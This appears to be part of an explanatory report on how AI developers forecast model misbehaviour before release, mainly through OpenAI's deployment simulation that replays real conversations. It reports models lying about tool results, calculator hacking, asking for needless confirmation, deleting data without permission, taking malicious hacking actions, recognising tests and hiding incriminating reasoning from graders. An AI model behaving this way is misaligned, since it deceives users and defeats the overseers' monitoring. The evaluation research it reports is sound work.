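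Making a test more realistic can also make it less suited to its purpose. Real users seldom ask for sabotage, so the easiest way to make a sabotage test more realistic is to remove the sabotage. Ahlqvist and colleagues scored how closely each audit followed its instructions, from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The main cause was GPT-5.5's advice to the auditor, which took the test's goal into account in about 9% of critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Audits that followed their instructions closely still showed gains in realism.

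Critique refinement also uses a lot of computation. When the researchers used a similar amount on longer audits with more branches, they found more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic scenes. A developer who mainly wants to find misconduct might prefer the longer audits, while one who suspects that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test has more reason to choose critique refinement for its realism.

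The newer models also recognised invented versions of ordinary work. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, then compared each audit with the original session. With either technique alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 correctly told the audit from the real session more than 80% of the time, well above the 62% that Souly and colleagues reported for older models in a similar comparison. The two set-ups differ, but the results suggest that models may be getting better at recognising tests as fast as evaluators make the tests more realistic.

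Making a test more realistic can also lower the measured rate of misconduct. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite an audit of Gemini agents in which a more realistic environment and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced sabotage to near zero.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described in mid-2026, takes its situations from a log of real use, so common situations appear in the test about as often as they do in that log. It works like this:

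1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Write a fixed set of instructions for a grading model for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
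5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

If the graders find 20 cases of a behaviour in 100,000 replayed conversations, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 replies. No one has to estimate separately how often the triggering situations arise.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They tracked 20 behaviours, such as lying about tools and producing forbidden sexual content, across four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, the Codex programming agent, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

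Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered one set before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Scores on hard prompts are poor predictors of the absolute rate of misbehavior in real use. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden violent content in 16.9% of its answers to the hard prompts for that category, but in about 0.014% of real replies, roughly 1,200 times less often. It never failed on the prompts about non-violent crime, but it gave forbidden help with such crime in 0.0114% of real replies.

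Hard prompts could still be useful if their scores rose and fell with the real rates. Across the nine behaviours that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremist content, for which every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and hard prompts in seven. The comparison also includes only rates that changed substantially, and a developer doesn't know before release which ones will. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and hard prompts in 16.

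Forecasts of real rates were often close in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), with a median error of 1.5-fold. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of about 7 or 15. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 the same as a rise from 10 to 100.

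A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are common in every release and others are always rare. For the 20 behaviours tracked in GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with about 0.87 from assuming nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues' own scoring led to the same conclusion. It measures how surprising the real counts would be if a forecast were correct. The simulation did better than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It won in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. These examples show both sides, in cases per 100,000 replies:

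| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
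| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that false statements about tools would triple, which a developer would want to know before release. It also made a prediction about calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

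On the same scoring, the simulation beat hard prompts for six of the nine shared behaviours, but the evidence for an overall advantage is fairly weak. With the forecasts registered before release, chance alone would produce an advantage at least as large 13% of the time. This fell to about 5% with the improved forecasts and after the researchers corrected an error that had put the hard prompts at a disadvantage.

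The replayed conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found it by running their automated search on a simulation of that release. This is encouraging, but it is a single example of a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

### Where the errors came from

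A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users start different conversations after release. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversation openings from its own period of use and from GPT-5.2's.

Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own openings kept the conversations similar in kind to those in real use, so any large difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. Comparing its replies to the old and new openings in the same simulation isolated the effect of the openings.

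The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating the replies with different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should avoid most of the very large errors.

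A developer could also measure the environment error on the current model and use it to adjust the forecast for the next model before release, much as roboticists use real trials to correct simulated ones. This would help only if the error stayed about the same from one model to the next.

Changes in the openings mattered less but are harder to fix. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Updates to the product's instructions may explain part of that variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and now think they should have used only the most recent ones.

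### Do models recognise a replayed conversation?

Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that reveal an invented test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce transcripts in traditional tests, simulated conversations and real use, then asked separate copies of it to classify them. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations.

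The copies mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations they mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2 also brought up tests unprompted much less often in real use than in traditional alignment tests. It reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in those tests. It reasoned about grading or oversight more generally in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of the test runs. On every measure, the rate in simulated use was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

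These low rates are partly due to the subject matter, since most real conversations involve tasks that wouldn't raise suspicion. A replay could therefore raise as little suspicion as real use on average and still not show how a model would behave in the few real conversations that do look like tests.

### Agents and simulated tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it acts on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the very damage that the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the result of each action, and gave it four aids:

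- the record of what happened in the original session
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past actions and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool this kind of judge, though they had strengthened the judge during those rounds too.

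The simulation was somewhat less convincing with a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's result, because several models had produced the original sessions.

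Across 54,218 replayed tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's for serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Astra's greater awareness of tests could have exaggerated the improvement. But when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This check can't rule out awareness that didn't appear in Astra's reasoning.

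### A version with public data

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three GPT-5 models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%.

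*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common behaviours from rare ones, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the last.

The predictions were much worse for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or about having finished a job. Errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the others. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% of those in the sample consist only of a greeting, so this kind of misconduct has few chances to occur.

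Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods ranked the same model as better in 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri stages dramatic temptations, while WildChat consists of ordinary chat. Both sets of scores may reflect a general tendency to behave well. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that the agreement arises because ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, largely determine Petri's overall scores. In that case, a good Petri score would be weaker evidence about high-stakes misconduct than it appears.

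An OpenAI model judged the replies in this comparison and may have favoured its own company's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too.

### Why developers still need stress tests

Deployment simulation estimates how often a model misbehaves in situations that are already common. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit could occur nearly 5,000 times a day on a service that handles a billion messages a day. Larger samples would lower the limit, and importance sampling might lower it further, but neither helps with situations missing from the logs.

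Astra's results depended heavily on the situations tested. In the simulation of ordinary work at OpenAI, it was flagged for serious misconduct in 0.06% of tasks. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, according to OpenAI, it took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, it took such actions in two of 500 runs. These results are compatible because employees seldom give a programming agent a hacking exercise in which every earlier attempt has failed. But a developer who had only the simulation of ordinary work would not have discovered the problem or learned that a clear prohibition mostly prevents it.

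New abilities create a similar gap. People use a more capable model for jobs they would not have given the old one, and a new tool allows actions that were impossible in earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from fairly similar models and don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability.

Most of the forecasts also cover only a single reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but those estimates were for common faults in chat. In the hacking incidents of 2026, models' own reasoning led them into attacks over many hundreds of actions. Testing one reply from an ordinary conversation would be unlikely to reproduce that.

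The graders are another weakness, because for many kinds of deception they rely on the model's written reasoning to judge its intent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Checking a forecast against real use wouldn't expose this problem, because the same graders produce both the predicted and the observed rate. If they miss half of a model's lies before release and half afterwards, the forecast will look perfect even though both rates are half the true one. Developers therefore also need tests in which they know what the model did without relying on the graders, such as a staged task with a planted file that the model has no legitimate reason to open.

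Outsiders can't easily check the forecasts either. In a forum post about the method, Williams and colleagues argue that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". Publishing the forecasts and scorecards would make a developer's safety claims more specific, but the developer would still keep the conversation logs, run the graders and report the score. Invented tests don't depend on private logs, so an outside evaluator can run them on any model it has access to.

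Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a method called LURE that combines the two approaches. It replays a real session with an agent and adds a test request at the end, so the model gets a realistic history and the evaluator still chooses what to tempt it with.
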